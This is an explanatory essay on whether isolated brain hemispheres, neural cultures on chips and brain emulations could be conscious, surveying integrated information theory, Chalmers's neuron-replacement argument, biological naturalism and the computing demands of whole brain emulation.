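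Recurrent processing theory requires less. It holds that the first wave of signals from the eye passes up through the visual areas without producing experience. Experience arises when higher areas send signals back and the loops between them bind features such as colour and shape into one object. The isolated hemisphere keeps much of this wiring and might use it on images it generates itself if slow waves didn't keep interrupting. A randomly connected culture is likely to contain plenty of loops, so Montoya and Montoya are too quick to rule the culture out because its lack of cortical layers and separate areas severely limits feedback. But as far as anyone knows, the culture has no representations of features for the loops to bind together.

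According to higher-order theories, a state such as seeing red is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Many supporters think this depends on the prefrontal cortex. A whole hemisphere has a prefrontal cortex, so it could meet this requirement if it woke up. The experiments provide no evidence that a small culture represents its own states.

The three children who lost the connections of only the back of a hemisphere have isolated tissue that includes visual cortex but no frontal lobe. This tissue showed the same slowing as the whole hemispheres, so it does not favor any of the theories. Wakeful activity there could have helped to separate them, because recurrent processing theory would allow such tissue to be conscious, while workspace theory and most higher-order theories would not.

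### Integrated information in a network of two

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed mainly by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is the theory most favourable to the idea that small pieces of tissue could be conscious. Its supporters start from features they believe every experience has, such as being specific and being a single whole, and look for physical systems with matching features. Under IIT, a conscious system has to affect itself in a specific way, as a whole that can't be reduced to separate parts. Integrated information, written *φ* (phi), measures this irreducibility.

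A simplified calculation shows how *φ* works. Take two units, A and B, that can each be on or off. At every step A copies B and B copies A. If both are on now, both will certainly be on at the next step. Now replace the signal from A to B with a coin toss. A will still be on, but B will be on only half the time, so the probability of the original outcome falls from 1 to ½. The loss is

*φ* = *p* log₂(*p* / *p*cut) = 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1

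where *p* is the probability with the network intact and *p*cut the probability after the cut. Cutting the other connection costs just as much, so the pair can't be divided for free.

If B copies A but A keeps its own value regardless of B, cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing, because B had no influence on A. *φ* is measured at the cut that does the least damage, so it is zero. Two units in a one-way chain therefore don't form a whole as two units in a loop do, even if they are just as active. The full calculation applies this test to both causes and effects and uses the smaller result.

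Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, give a more realistic example with three noisy units. The whole network has a *φ* of 0.13, one pair has 0.17, and one member of that pair has 0.04 by itself. Under this theory, only the system with the highest *φ* among those that overlap is conscious. Here that is the pair, so the third unit is excluded even though it interacts with the other two. A separate quantity, capital *Φ*, measures how much consciousness the pair has by adding up the integrated information of all the parts and relations within it.

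IIT sets no minimum size for consciousness, so if it is correct, even a few neurons connected in loops could have a tiny amount of experience. Its supporters would expect much more in a hemisphere, although they would expect slow waves to reduce the amount, as they think happens in dreamless sleep. The theory also implies that surgery could create a second conscious system in the same head, because the damaged hemisphere could have been part of a larger conscious whole before it was disconnected.

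Montoya and Montoya conclude that IIT is the only theory they considered under which DishBrain could be conscious, and they infer a high *φ* from its firing rates and its improvement at Pong. But the one-way chain has a *φ* of zero no matter how much it fires. To calculate *φ*, researchers need to know what the network would do next from every possible state. For ten on-or-off neurons, that takes a table of about a million probabilities. For the roughly 300 neurons of a roundworm, the number of entries has 181 digits, so nobody can calculate *φ* for a culture of 800,000 neurons.

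Even a positive result might not mean that the culture is one conscious thing. Weak connections between groups of cells lower the *φ* of the whole, so the highest values might belong to many small clusters. The dish could then contain thousands of tiny experiences but have none as a whole. A positive *φ* also wouldn't mean that anything in the dish feels pain, since Albantakis and colleagues don't count feeling good or bad among the features every experience must have.

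IIT's main weakness is its claim that these features are enough. Albantakis and colleagues argue that no further physical property can be necessary because no other feature is common to all experiences. But a list of what all experiences have in common may not explain why experience exists at all. Croxford and Bayne also doubt that IIT's starting points are self-evident, and they don't think a theory this disputed should decide by itself how people treat organoids. IIT does at least give a reason to examine how a culture is wired rather than how well it plays a game. Likewise, under IIT, whether a digital computer is conscious depends on the physical chip rather than the program.

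### Does consciousness need a body?

Some philosophers think theories about processing inside the brain leave out something essential. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argue that perceptual consciousness may be an interaction between an organism and its surroundings. Croxford and Bayne quote their comparison of a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which could go through all the same internal states without digesting anything. If this applied to all experience, the disconnected hemisphere couldn't be conscious. But the argument is much less convincing for dreams, in which people experience things that aren't there.

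Croxford and Bayne defend a weaker requirement that dreams don't contradict. They argue that only a brain that has had a body and interacted with the world has a real chance of being conscious. A brain may acquire the organisation it needs for consciousness only through use, just as people learn to read only after contact with written words. As evidence, they cite people born with cataracts in both eyes, who never see normally if the cataracts are removed after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults recover normal vision as soon as a surgeon removes them, even decades later.

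The cataract evidence shows that a brain needs experience to develop normal sight, but not that it needs experience to be conscious, because a child with cataracts is conscious throughout. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, a 2025 review, considers it premature to dismiss organoid consciousness on the grounds that organoids have no body. Still, Croxford and Bayne are right that every brain known to be conscious has had a body, so anyone who thinks isolated tissue can be conscious without one needs to provide evidence.

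They deliberately leave aside tissue with artificial senses or movement, so their argument doesn't directly cover a culture in a closed loop. The CL1 cultures that steered by smell had a history of interaction, but it consisted of a few pulse rates and three possible moves, and the cultures had no body to keep alive. No one knows how much interaction is enough.

Their second argument is more of a problem for these cultures. On many theories, conscious states represent something, and a pattern represents something only if a system uses it that way. Seaweed on a beach might spell "dragon" by chance, but it isn't a word unless someone reads it. DishBrain's spikes moved a paddle because software treated them as instructions. No one knows whether any of the cells used other cells' activity as information about the ball. The argument is less of a problem for the isolated hemisphere, which may still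 contain the circuits that once used its signals for vision and memory.

### A missing brainstem

The neuroscientist Björn Merker locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, which combines signals about the body's needs with signals about its surroundings. On his view, neither the hemisphere nor a cortical culture is conscious, but a whole brain outside the body might be if its brainstem still worked. Croxford and Bayne argue that growing midbrain tissue in a dish wouldn't be enough, because the tissue would have no body or surroundings to combine information about.

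Bayne and colleagues distinguish two readings of views that stress the brainstem's role in consciousness. The brainstem might only switch the cortex on, as lightning can start a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. In that case electrical or chemical stimulation might replace it, and an isolated hemisphere could perhaps wake up. Or brainstem activity might be part of consciousness itself, in which case stimulating the cortex would not make up for its absence.

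Slow waves fit both possibilities, since the cortex would slow down either way. Researchers could stimulate isolated cortex and see whether wakeful activity returned. Even if it did, they could not be sure that the tissue was having experiences, and in a patient the stimulation could create a conscious being with no way to communicate or ask for it to stop. Bayne and colleagues raise the possibility of studying the operation in animals, which would avoid the risk to patients, though the animals might suffer.

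### Why nobody can ask the hemisphere

People normally judge whether someone is conscious by what that person says and does. Doctors can test some patients who can't move by asking them to imagine something and looking for a matching change in brain activity. About 15 per cent of patients who seem to be in a vegetative state can produce one. The isolated hemisphere can't hear the request. If the patient says that nothing feels unusual, that is evidence only about the connected half, which has no access to the other. The isolated hemisphere also can't describe any experiences afterwards, as dreamers and people on ketamine can.

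Cultures have the opposite problem, because the equipment gives them an output whether or not they experience anything. A decoder that turns spikes into moves in Doom could just as easily turn them into the words "I am in pain", but the person who wrote the decoder would have chosen those words.

### Measuring complexity instead

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) does not depend on the senses or the muscles. A magnetic pulse through the skull activates a patch of cortex, and an EEG records how the activity spreads. Software then measures how much the resulting pattern can be compressed, like a computer file. If the response stays in one place or is the same in every area, the pattern compresses well and the index is low. The index is high when many areas respond in different ways, which requires the cortex to be both connected and varied.

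Researchers calibrated PCI on people who could report their experiences, either at the time or after waking. It detects consciousness in dreams and under ketamine, and it identifies conscious patients who respond barely or not at all. Colombo et al. and Bauer et al. both suggest trying it on isolated hemispheres. PCI would be a better test than a few minutes of resting EEG because it can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. The main obstacle is the risk of stimulating seizure-prone tissue.

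The equivalent measurement would be easy to make in a dish. A multielectrode array can already deliver a pulse and record what follows, and a program could compress the recording. But the resulting number would be hard to interpret. The human scale is based on signals from across a whole cortex, so it wouldn't apply to a value based on spikes from a few square millimetres of cells. Researchers can't calibrate a new scale either, because no cell culture has ever been able to confirm that it was conscious.

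In 2020 Bayne and his co-authors thought that similar results from a well-founded measure in a nonhuman case would be "highly suggestive of consciousness". Four years later, Croxford and Bayne were more doubtful, since nobody knows how much complexity an organoid would need to be conscious. The later view is more persuasive for cultures. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), a reply to the original paper, raises the more basic objection that a measure of cortical complexity may not measure subjective experience. This objection applies less to people than to tissue, because researchers have checked the index against people's reports and no such check exists for tissue.

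PCI could still be useful for comparing cultures with each other. If organoids' responses grew more complex with age, or one type of assembloid gave more complex responses than the rest, a committee would have reason to look more closely. A low score would be less reassuring than it is in a patient, because organoid consciousness, if it exists, might depend on different patterns of activity.

### Tissue that was once part of someone

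An isolated hemisphere and a culture may both be unconscious, but for different reasons. The hemisphere developed in a living child and probably contributed to that child's experiences. It still has much of its large-scale organisation but seems to lack the right kind of activity. A culture may never have had that organisation, so making it more active might not help. The hemisphere is therefore the stronger candidate for consciousness on nearly every theory, though having once supported consciousness doesn't prove that it still can.

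The difference also affects what it would mean for the tissue to become conscious. Bayne and colleagues ask whether an aware hemisphere would be a second person or the same patient with two separate streams of experience. It might contain some of the patient's memories, and its interests could conflict with those of the hemisphere that talks to the doctors. A conscious culture would not raise this question, because its neurons were grown from donated cells and were never part of the donor's brain.

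Hemispherotomy could also help show how much it matters that brain tissue has a history in a body. Bauer and colleagues analysed eight isolated hemispheres, including one in a person who had the operation before the age of one and one in a person who had it at 49. Eight cases with different kinds of damage are too few for a fair comparison by age. But if a larger study found that hemispheres isolated in infancy had developed much the same networks as those isolated in adulthood, it would weaken the claim that brain tissue needs years in a body to become organised. If the hemispheres isolated in infancy were much less organised, the case against consciousness in cultures and organoids would be stronger.

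## Replacing neurons with silicon: whether a mixed system could be a mind

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines silicon chips replacing a brain's neurons one by one while all its connections are kept. He argues that the person's experience would stay the same throughout. If he is right, a mind needs a brain's organisation but not living neurons, and a mixture of tissue and silicon could be a mind. Neural cultures on chips already combine the two, but their silicon stimulates the neurons and records their activity rather than replacing them.

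### One neuron at a time

Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and outside inputs. The description leaves out what the components are made of. He claims that any system that shares a conscious being's functional organisation, in enough detail to determine how the being would behave in any situation, has exactly the same experiences. He thinks describing the organisation at the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough.

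His argument assumes the opposite and tries to show that the consequences are hard to believe:

1. Suppose that a person is conscious and that a silicon copy with the same functional organisation is not.
2. A series of small replacements could lead from the person to the copy without changing the functional organisation at any stage.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience would have to disappear, either suddenly or by fading.
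4. A sudden disappearance would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any that scientists have found.
5. Fading would leave a rational, attentive person badly wrong about their own experience.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the copy is probably conscious after all.

In this thought experiment, tiny converters on the first chip turn incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's response back into chemical and electrical signals. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, an ordinary digital connection can link their chips, so only chips next to living cells need converters. When every neuron has been replaced, none of the processing is biochemical.

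If experience vanished suddenly, a single neuron could make the difference, and switching between that neuron and its chip would turn a whole field of experience on and off. Gradual fading avoids this problem but creates another, which Chalmers illustrates with Joe, a man with half his neurons replaced by chips. At a basketball game, Joe praises the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only pale pink or murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe keeps his abilities, unlike people falling asleep, whose abilities fade along with their experience. He also reasons as well as anyone, whereas people with brain damage who insist that they can see when they are blind have impaired reasoning.

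### A change that nobody could notice

Even if the copy is conscious, it might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers addresses this possibility with a second argument. He divides the replacement into ten steps, each covering a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, so at least one step must change the colour noticeably. If the silicon version of that tenth were installed in the person's head as a backup, with a switch, each flick of the switch would change the colour. But the person would never remark on it, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way. The colours would "dance" before the person, who would notice nothing even while paying full attention.

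Chalmers finds this even less believable than fading. But Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, replies that if the signals returning to the front of the brain are identical, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change. The design of the experiment guarantees that the person won't report one. Chalmers says that if someone ran the experiment, the subject would report a constant red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But his opponents predict the same report, so it couldn't be evidence against them.

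The argument therefore depends on the principle that rational, attentive people notice large changes in their experience. This is plausible, but all the evidence for it comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. Chalmers presents his conclusion as the most plausible option rather than a proof, which is about as much as the argument can support.

### Searle's trapped patient

The philosopher John Searle accepts that experience might fade but denies that the person would be mistaken about it. He imagines a patient who is going blind as chips replace their neurons. The patient knows this and wants to cry out, but the belief can't affect their behaviour, and they hear their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

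Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head corresponds to this panicked belief, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway and Searle doesn't think the chips have beliefs of their own. This answers Searle's version of the story well, but it doesn't rule out Joe, who has no hidden panic and is simply wrong.

Other critics reject the second premise, that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Seth collects several of their examples in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. One, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places, not only at synapses. Another is a recent finding that some spikes help protect a neuron from damaging by-products of its metabolism. A chip has no such by-products,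 so to fire at the right moments it would have to calculate what the missing cell's metabolism would have been doing.

These examples show that a good replacement would have to copy much more than a neuron's response to its synapses. They don't show that such a replacement is impossible, since a chip could in principle calculate the effects of metabolism too. Chalmers also points out that if silicon can't copy the function, his principle doesn't apply to silicon and so isn't refuted. But Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the required organisation. The principle could therefore be true even if a conscious silicon brain is impossible.

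### The case for a living substrate

Seth's biological naturalism is the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them are. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. When the signals come from inside the body, the guess mainly helps to control the body, for example by keeping blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they are perceptions of how well this regulation is going.

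Like the body as a whole, each neuron has to regulate itself to stay alive. It also constantly rebuilds its own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis. Computers don't do this. Seth infers that a living brain has no clean boundary between its material and the process that material carries out, so the same process may not be possible in another material.

The early steps of Seth's argument give a reason to think that life explains much about what human experience is like. The further step, that only living things could have experiences, is weaker, and Seth says the case is "not watertight". In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties the article discusses might not be unique to living systems.

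A functionalist can also ask what the living material contributes. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept that a simulation without metabolism might lack something essential, but argue that anyone who thinks so must say what metabolism does for consciousness. The difference in material matters only if no other material can do the same job, in which case the simulation fails. They don't think matching behaviour is enough, because an artificial system must also have internal parts that correspond to the brain's and respond in corresponding ways when disturbed. A giant table listing the right response to every input would fail this test.

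Seth and the functionalists are closer than they appear, and disagree mainly about how fine a level of detail a copy must reproduce. Seth allows that the special properties of living matter may turn out to be patterns of functional organisation at a finer level, and Kanai and Ma would require a copy to include such patterns.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose a position between the two, which they call biological computationalism. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they agree that brains compute but argue that they do so in an unusual way, with three features:

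- Discrete events such as spikes interact with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry.
- No level of the brain works as software that could be separated from the hardware beneath it.
- Limits on energy shape what the brain can represent and how it learns.

They conclude that "the algorithm is the substrate". Their view allows for consciousness outside biology, because engineers might build other materials that compute this way, but it implies that more powerful digital programs may never be enough to produce it.

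Milinkovic and Aru argue only that *if* consciousness depends on this kind of computation, a conscious machine may need it too. They give good reasons to think that brains work this way but much weaker reasons to think that consciousness depends on it. In *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), the neurologist Steven Novella accepts the first two features but suspects that the energy limits are incidental, and thinks a fully simulated brain would be conscious. The three features can't be sufficient for consciousness either, because heart muscle also produces electrical pulses, depends on continuous chemistry and has a limited energy supply, and few people think that it is conscious. A neural culture on a chip meets the requirement for a living substrate, which a supercomputer doesn't, but this only leaves open the possibility that the culture is conscious.

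### A perfect simulation with no integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a reason to doubt digital minds that doesn't depend on whether the system is alive. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch conclude that a computer simulating a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses would not be conscious, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around itself.

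The reason is that *φ*, the theory's measure of how far a system is irreducible to its parts, depends on the physical circuits and not on the program. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) illustrates this with a system of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates everything the system does. The four gates form a single irreducible whole, but the computer as a whole has a *φ* of zero. Some small groups of its gates have a *φ* above zero, but their structure would be the same whatever system the computer was simulating.

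One-way connections help explain why a conventional processor, despite its many gates, has a *φ* of zero as a whole. Its clock drives the other circuits but they don't drive it, as in a one-way chain of two units, which also has a *φ* of zero. Running a perfect brain simulation wouldn't change the clock or its wiring, so the processor's *φ* would still be zero.

IIT doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon, though. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Replacing each neuron with a separate chip, wired to its neighbours as the neuron was, might therefore preserve experience, but transferring all the chips' work to one shared processor would not.

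Chalmers disagrees about the shared processor. He imagines tiny people who each do the job of one neuron, then has them take over each other's jobs until one person does everything, keeping written notes of every neuron's state. He thinks experience would survive as long as the notes preserved the causal organisation. A conventional computer works in much the same way, with a processor updating many stored values. IIT implies that a conscious being could lose its experience during such a transfer while still describing it perfectly, which is the fading that Chalmers finds implausible. Supporters of IIT accept that systems can behave alike and differ in experience. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small networks that produce the same outputs and pass through the same sequence of overall states, yet have different causal structures and so, on their theory, differ in experience.

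Kanai and Ma question two of IIT's assumptions. The first is that a computer's basic units must be its hardware elements. They suggest that some combination of those elements might capture the system's own organisation better. The second is that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, the one with the most integrated information. Without that rule, a simulation might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whether or not it was conscious at the level of its gates. They claim that IIT's conclusion about simulations depends on this rule, but not that they have refuted it.

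A simulated star exerts no gravity, but a simulated calculator does add. The comparison with a star therefore doesn't settle whether a simulation could be conscious, because the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like gravity or more like addition.

### Cells, chip or the whole loop

The replacement argument can't show that a CL1 is conscious, because it starts with a conscious person and is about whether their experience would survive. If a culture feels nothing, replacing its neurons with perfect chips would produce a silicon system that also feels nothing. The CL1's chip also only connects neurons to the game and doesn't replace them.

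The remaining candidates for a mind are the cells alone, the cells with the chip, and the whole loop including the game. Biological naturalism favours the cells, since they are the only living part. IIT probably does too. Albantakis and colleagues hold that a conscious system's structure depends on interactions among its own parts, not on its interactions with its environment. Including the computer would add parts with only one-way connections, such as the clock. A smaller loop of cells and selected circuits might have some integrated information, but the densely connected cells would probably have more, in which case IIT excludes the larger system.

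The loop is a better candidate for those who think perceptual experience is an interaction between an organism and its surroundings. A functionalist could also include the electronics if the mental state depended partly on what they did. Kanai and Ma would draw the boundary around whatever a conscious system needs for its organisation, including its body or environment if necessary. But their method compares a copy with a system already known to be conscious, and a culture isn't a copy of such a system.

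*Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) proposes three conditions for deciding when tissue and software form one computing system. The tissue's activity must change what the software learns, the software must influence the tissue, and both must adapt measurably to each other over time. The paper states that this framework isn't about consciousness.

By this standard, the navigation study on the CL1 was not a hybrid, because Zhou and colleagues kept the software fixed. The Doom system's software learned from the cells and stimulated them, but nobody has shown that the cells adapted. The mouse organoids that balanced a pole come closest, because both the training program and the tissue changed, though the tissue changed only briefly. The experiments that best isolate learning in cells are therefore poor examples of a joint system.

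If the candidate mind is the loop, stopping the game ends it, and loading a different game creates another. If the candidate is the cells, they remain a candidate when the screen is off, so anyone worried about their welfare has to consider how the laboratory treats them between sessions.

### How much passes through the electrodes

The electrodes carry very little information compared with the amount that could pass between the cells. A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose each neuron fires once a second on average, and divide time into hundredths of a second, the interval at which DishBrain's software moved the paddle. The chance of a spike in any interval is then *p* = 0.01, and the most information one neuron's activity can carry per interval is

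*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.08 bits

or about 8 bits a second. The table compares this with what the games sent and received.

| Signal | Approximate maximum, bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pong to culture | 120 | One of 8 electrodes, up to 40 times a second |
| Culture to Pong | 100 | Up or down, 100 times a second |
| Navigation game to culture | 0.4 | One of 3 smells and 2 kinds of feedback, every 6 seconds |
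| Culture to navigation game | 0.3 | One of 3 moves, every 6 seconds |
| Spikes within a culture of 800,000 neurons | 6.5 million | 8 bits a second from each neuron |

The first row leaves out the small amount of information in the exact timing of the pulses. The last row is much too high for a real culture because it assumes every neuron fires independently, whereas cultures tend to fire in bursts. But even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, it would still be more than 500 times what the Pong game sent in.

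DishBrain took about 20 million voltage readings a second, but its software reduced them to a choice between up and down, so the recording is less impressive than that rate suggests. Delay is less of a problem. Barros and colleagues report that existing systems can respond to a spike with a pulse in under 10 milliseconds.

The low bandwidth between the game and the culture is a reason to treat them as separate systems, but more bandwidth alone wouldn't make them one. A screen sends a viewer far more information than Pong sent the cells, and it isn't usually counted as part of the viewer's mind. It also matters whether each side depends on the details of the other's activity, and the Pong program responded only to the balance of activity between a few regions of the culture.

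### One brain in billions of baths

Software can link cultures to each other as well as to a game, as in HIVE, the network of 15 CL1s. Zuboff's 1981 philosophical tale *The Story of a Brain* explores how far the parts of a brain could be separated. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. One night a drunken watchman knocks it into two halves.

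The scientists first plan to join the halves with wires, but signals would take slightly longer to cross than before, which would upset the timing. Radio has the same problem. They then give each half a device that plays the signals that half would have received from the other. The timing is now perfect, but neither half affects the other. Since each half still gets the right signals, the scientists see no reason to keep them in the same laboratory or even run them on the same day. A thousand years later, every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant, and a programmed device tells it when to fire.

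An attendant called Spoilar then realizes that if neurons needn't be close together, affect each other or keep their identity, one neuron can stand in for every other neuron of its type. All the firings required for any experience would already be happening in the attendants' heads. Every possible experience would then exist almost everywhere, and nobody could trust the experiences that had led people to believe in neurons. At least one of the conditions that the scientists abandoned must therefore matter.

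The most likely missing ingredient is causal connection between the halves of the brain. When wires join them, activity in one half still causes activity in the other, and Chalmers's functional organisation would survive if the scientists could match the original timing. It doesn't survive with the programmed devices, because disturbing one half would no longer change the other. Kanai and Ma exclude a recording of brain activity for the same reason, and IIT would treat the separated halves as two systems. In a modern version of the puzzle, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022, *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*) imagine that researchers record every spike in someone's brain during an experience and later play them back into the same neurons. In both stories the neurons are alive and fire in the right pattern. If experience is still missing, a mind needs living neurons to *cause* each other's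 activity, or something else that does the same job.

This gives a test for linked cultures. If software only counts their votes, no culture affects any other, and they don't form a single mind. If it turns spikes in one culture into pulses in another, and back again, they resemble the halves joined by wires. A recording of the first culture could give the second exactly the same input for a whole session, so watching them perform wouldn't show whether the cultures were affecting each other. Researchers would have to disturb one culture and see whether the effect reached the others and came back. News reports about HIVE don't describe such a test. Passing it would show that the cultures form one causal system, which most of these views consider necessary for a single mind but far from sufficient.

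The link would also carry far less information than the neurons' own spikes could. If all 60 usable electrodes on a CL1 could independently send a pulse or no pulse every hundredth of a second, they would deliver at most 6,000 bits a second. By the same generous calculation as before, the spikes of 200,000 neurons could carry 1.6 million. Each electrode pulse can also set off a whole group of cells, whereas Zuboff's wires restored every severed connection. Delay may matter less than in Zuboff's story, because separate cultures have no original timing to preserve and might adapt to a slower connection.

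Electrodes transmit only electrical pulses, while nitric oxide and other chemical signals stay in the dish. If Milinkovic and Aru are right that continuous chemistry is part of how neurons compute, software could pass results between cultures without joining the cultures into a single computation.

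## The whole brain emulation roadmap: levels of detail and the computing each needs

Chalmers thought a copy of a brain would probably keep the brain's experiences if it reproduced what each neuron does. Some of his critics believe it would also need nitric oxide signals and the metabolism of each cell. Anyone who wants to build the copy on a computer also has to choose how much detail to include, and that choice can change the computing needed by a factor of a quadrillion. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked through the options in *Whole Brain Emulation* after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and researchers still use their roadmap as a starting point.

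### Eleven levels, from programs to molecules

The roadmap has eleven levels of detail. A level 1 model handles information in an abstract form and contains nothing that corresponds to a neuron. Level 2 has brain regions and the connections between them, and level 11 would include quantum interactions between molecules. For the levels in between, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much memory a human brain would need and how many calculations a second, where a calculation is something like adding or multiplying two numbers. These are the figures as they published them:

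| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4. Spiking network | Every neuron's spikes and every synapse's strength | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10¹⁶ |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
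| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of proteins that work together | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 9. Distribution | Also where in the cell they are | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most people thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about abstract models, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9.

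All of these answers depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level the details stop affecting what happens above it. Computers have this property. The currents in a chip vary slightly, but a program that imitates the chip only has to keep track of ones and zeros. Turbulent water doesn't have it, because small swirls change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is not feasible if brains also lack scale separation. Milinkovic and Aru come close to saying that brains do lack it when they claim that no level of the brain works as separable software.

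Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small disturbances sometimes grow into large ones. But brains keep working despite a great deal of random noise, which suggests that many small differences don't matter.

Sandberg and Bostrom rate an emulation's success separately from its level of detail. Their scale starts with a parts list and a complete scan. A working model might then produce basic activity such as sleep, then the full behaviour and learning ability of its species, then the memories and skills of one individual. The top two levels are a "mind emulation", which has experiences of the same kind as the original's, and an emulation that is a continuation of the original person. They leave these two aside, so their estimates are for a computer that behaves like a particular brain, whether or not it is conscious.

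### Point neurons, ion channels and compartments

The simplest common model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which has one equation:

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*rest) + *RI*

Here *u* is the neuron's voltage, *I* is the current from its synapses and *R* is the resistance of its membrane. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value *u*rest at a speed that depends on *τ*. If it reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. This takes about five calculations for each millisecond of simulated time, but the model can't produce many of the patterns of real neurons, such as rapid bursts of spikes. A model by Eugene Izhikevich adds a second variable for the neuron's recovery and reproduces most of these patterns with about 13 calculations per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that solving Izhikevich's model accurately can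 take hundreds or thousands.

Both models imitate the spike without its cause. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which its inventors developed from experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre, includes the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − Σ *g*ₖ(*V* − *E*ₖ)

The sum covers each type of channel *k*. *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, *g*ₖ measures how far the channels are open, and *E*ₖ is the voltage at which current through them would stop. The channels open and close as the voltage changes, so the equations produce spikes without the programmer having to add a threshold. The model needs about 1,200 calculations per millisecond.

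All three are point neurons if the whole cell has a single voltage. Every input then has the same effect wherever it arrives. In a real neuron, two signals that arrive together can set off a local spike if they reach the same branch of a dendrite, but might do nothing if they reach different branches. Multi-compartment models capture this by dividing the cell into short sections, each with its own voltage and channels, and letting current flow between neighbouring sections.

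Nobody has settled how many compartments a simulated neuron needs. Sandberg and Bostrom use roughly one for each synapse, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, write that two to five are enough in many situations. Even 10,000 compartments would leave out the proteins and gene activity that help make memories last, unless the modeller added them separately.

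### An estimate for the human brain

A rough estimate needs only a few numbers. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives a figure that implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per human neuron. With 86 billion neurons, that makes about 4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Suppose that each neuron fires once a second on average, and that a synapse needs ten calculations whenever a spike arrives. The synapses then require

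4 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 calculations = 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second

Izhikevich's model adds about 10¹⁵ for the neurons themselves, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁵. For memory, Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per synapse, half to identify the neuron at the other end and half for the synapse's current state:

4 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 bytes ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 3 petabytes. This is slightly too low, because four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons. A program would need a fifth byte or a shortcut, such as numbering the neurons separately on each processor.

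More detail raises the two totals at very different rates:

| Model of the human brain | Calculations per second | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, with synapses updated only when spikes arrive | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3 |
| Point neurons, with every synapse updated each millisecond | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| The same, updated every tenth of a millisecond | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 |
| Five compartments per neuron with ion channels, synapses updated only when spikes arrive | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 3 |
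| One compartment with ion channels for each synapse | 5 × 10²⁰ | 9 |
| Level 6, with 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |

Simulating a compartment for every synapse, instead of treating each neuron as a single point, takes 100,000 times as many calculations but only three times as much memory. Most of the memory stores which neurons connect to which, and even the simplest model needs that information.

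The first row is so low because a synapse needs no calculations between spikes. If neurons fired more often, the synapses would need more, reaching 4 × 10¹⁶ calculations at ten spikes a second. Programs that update everything at fixed intervals are easier to write. A step of a tenth of a millisecond is about the time an ion channel takes to open, but tracking channels and enzymes individually would require steps ten to a thousand times shorter, which could push the fifth row above 10²³.

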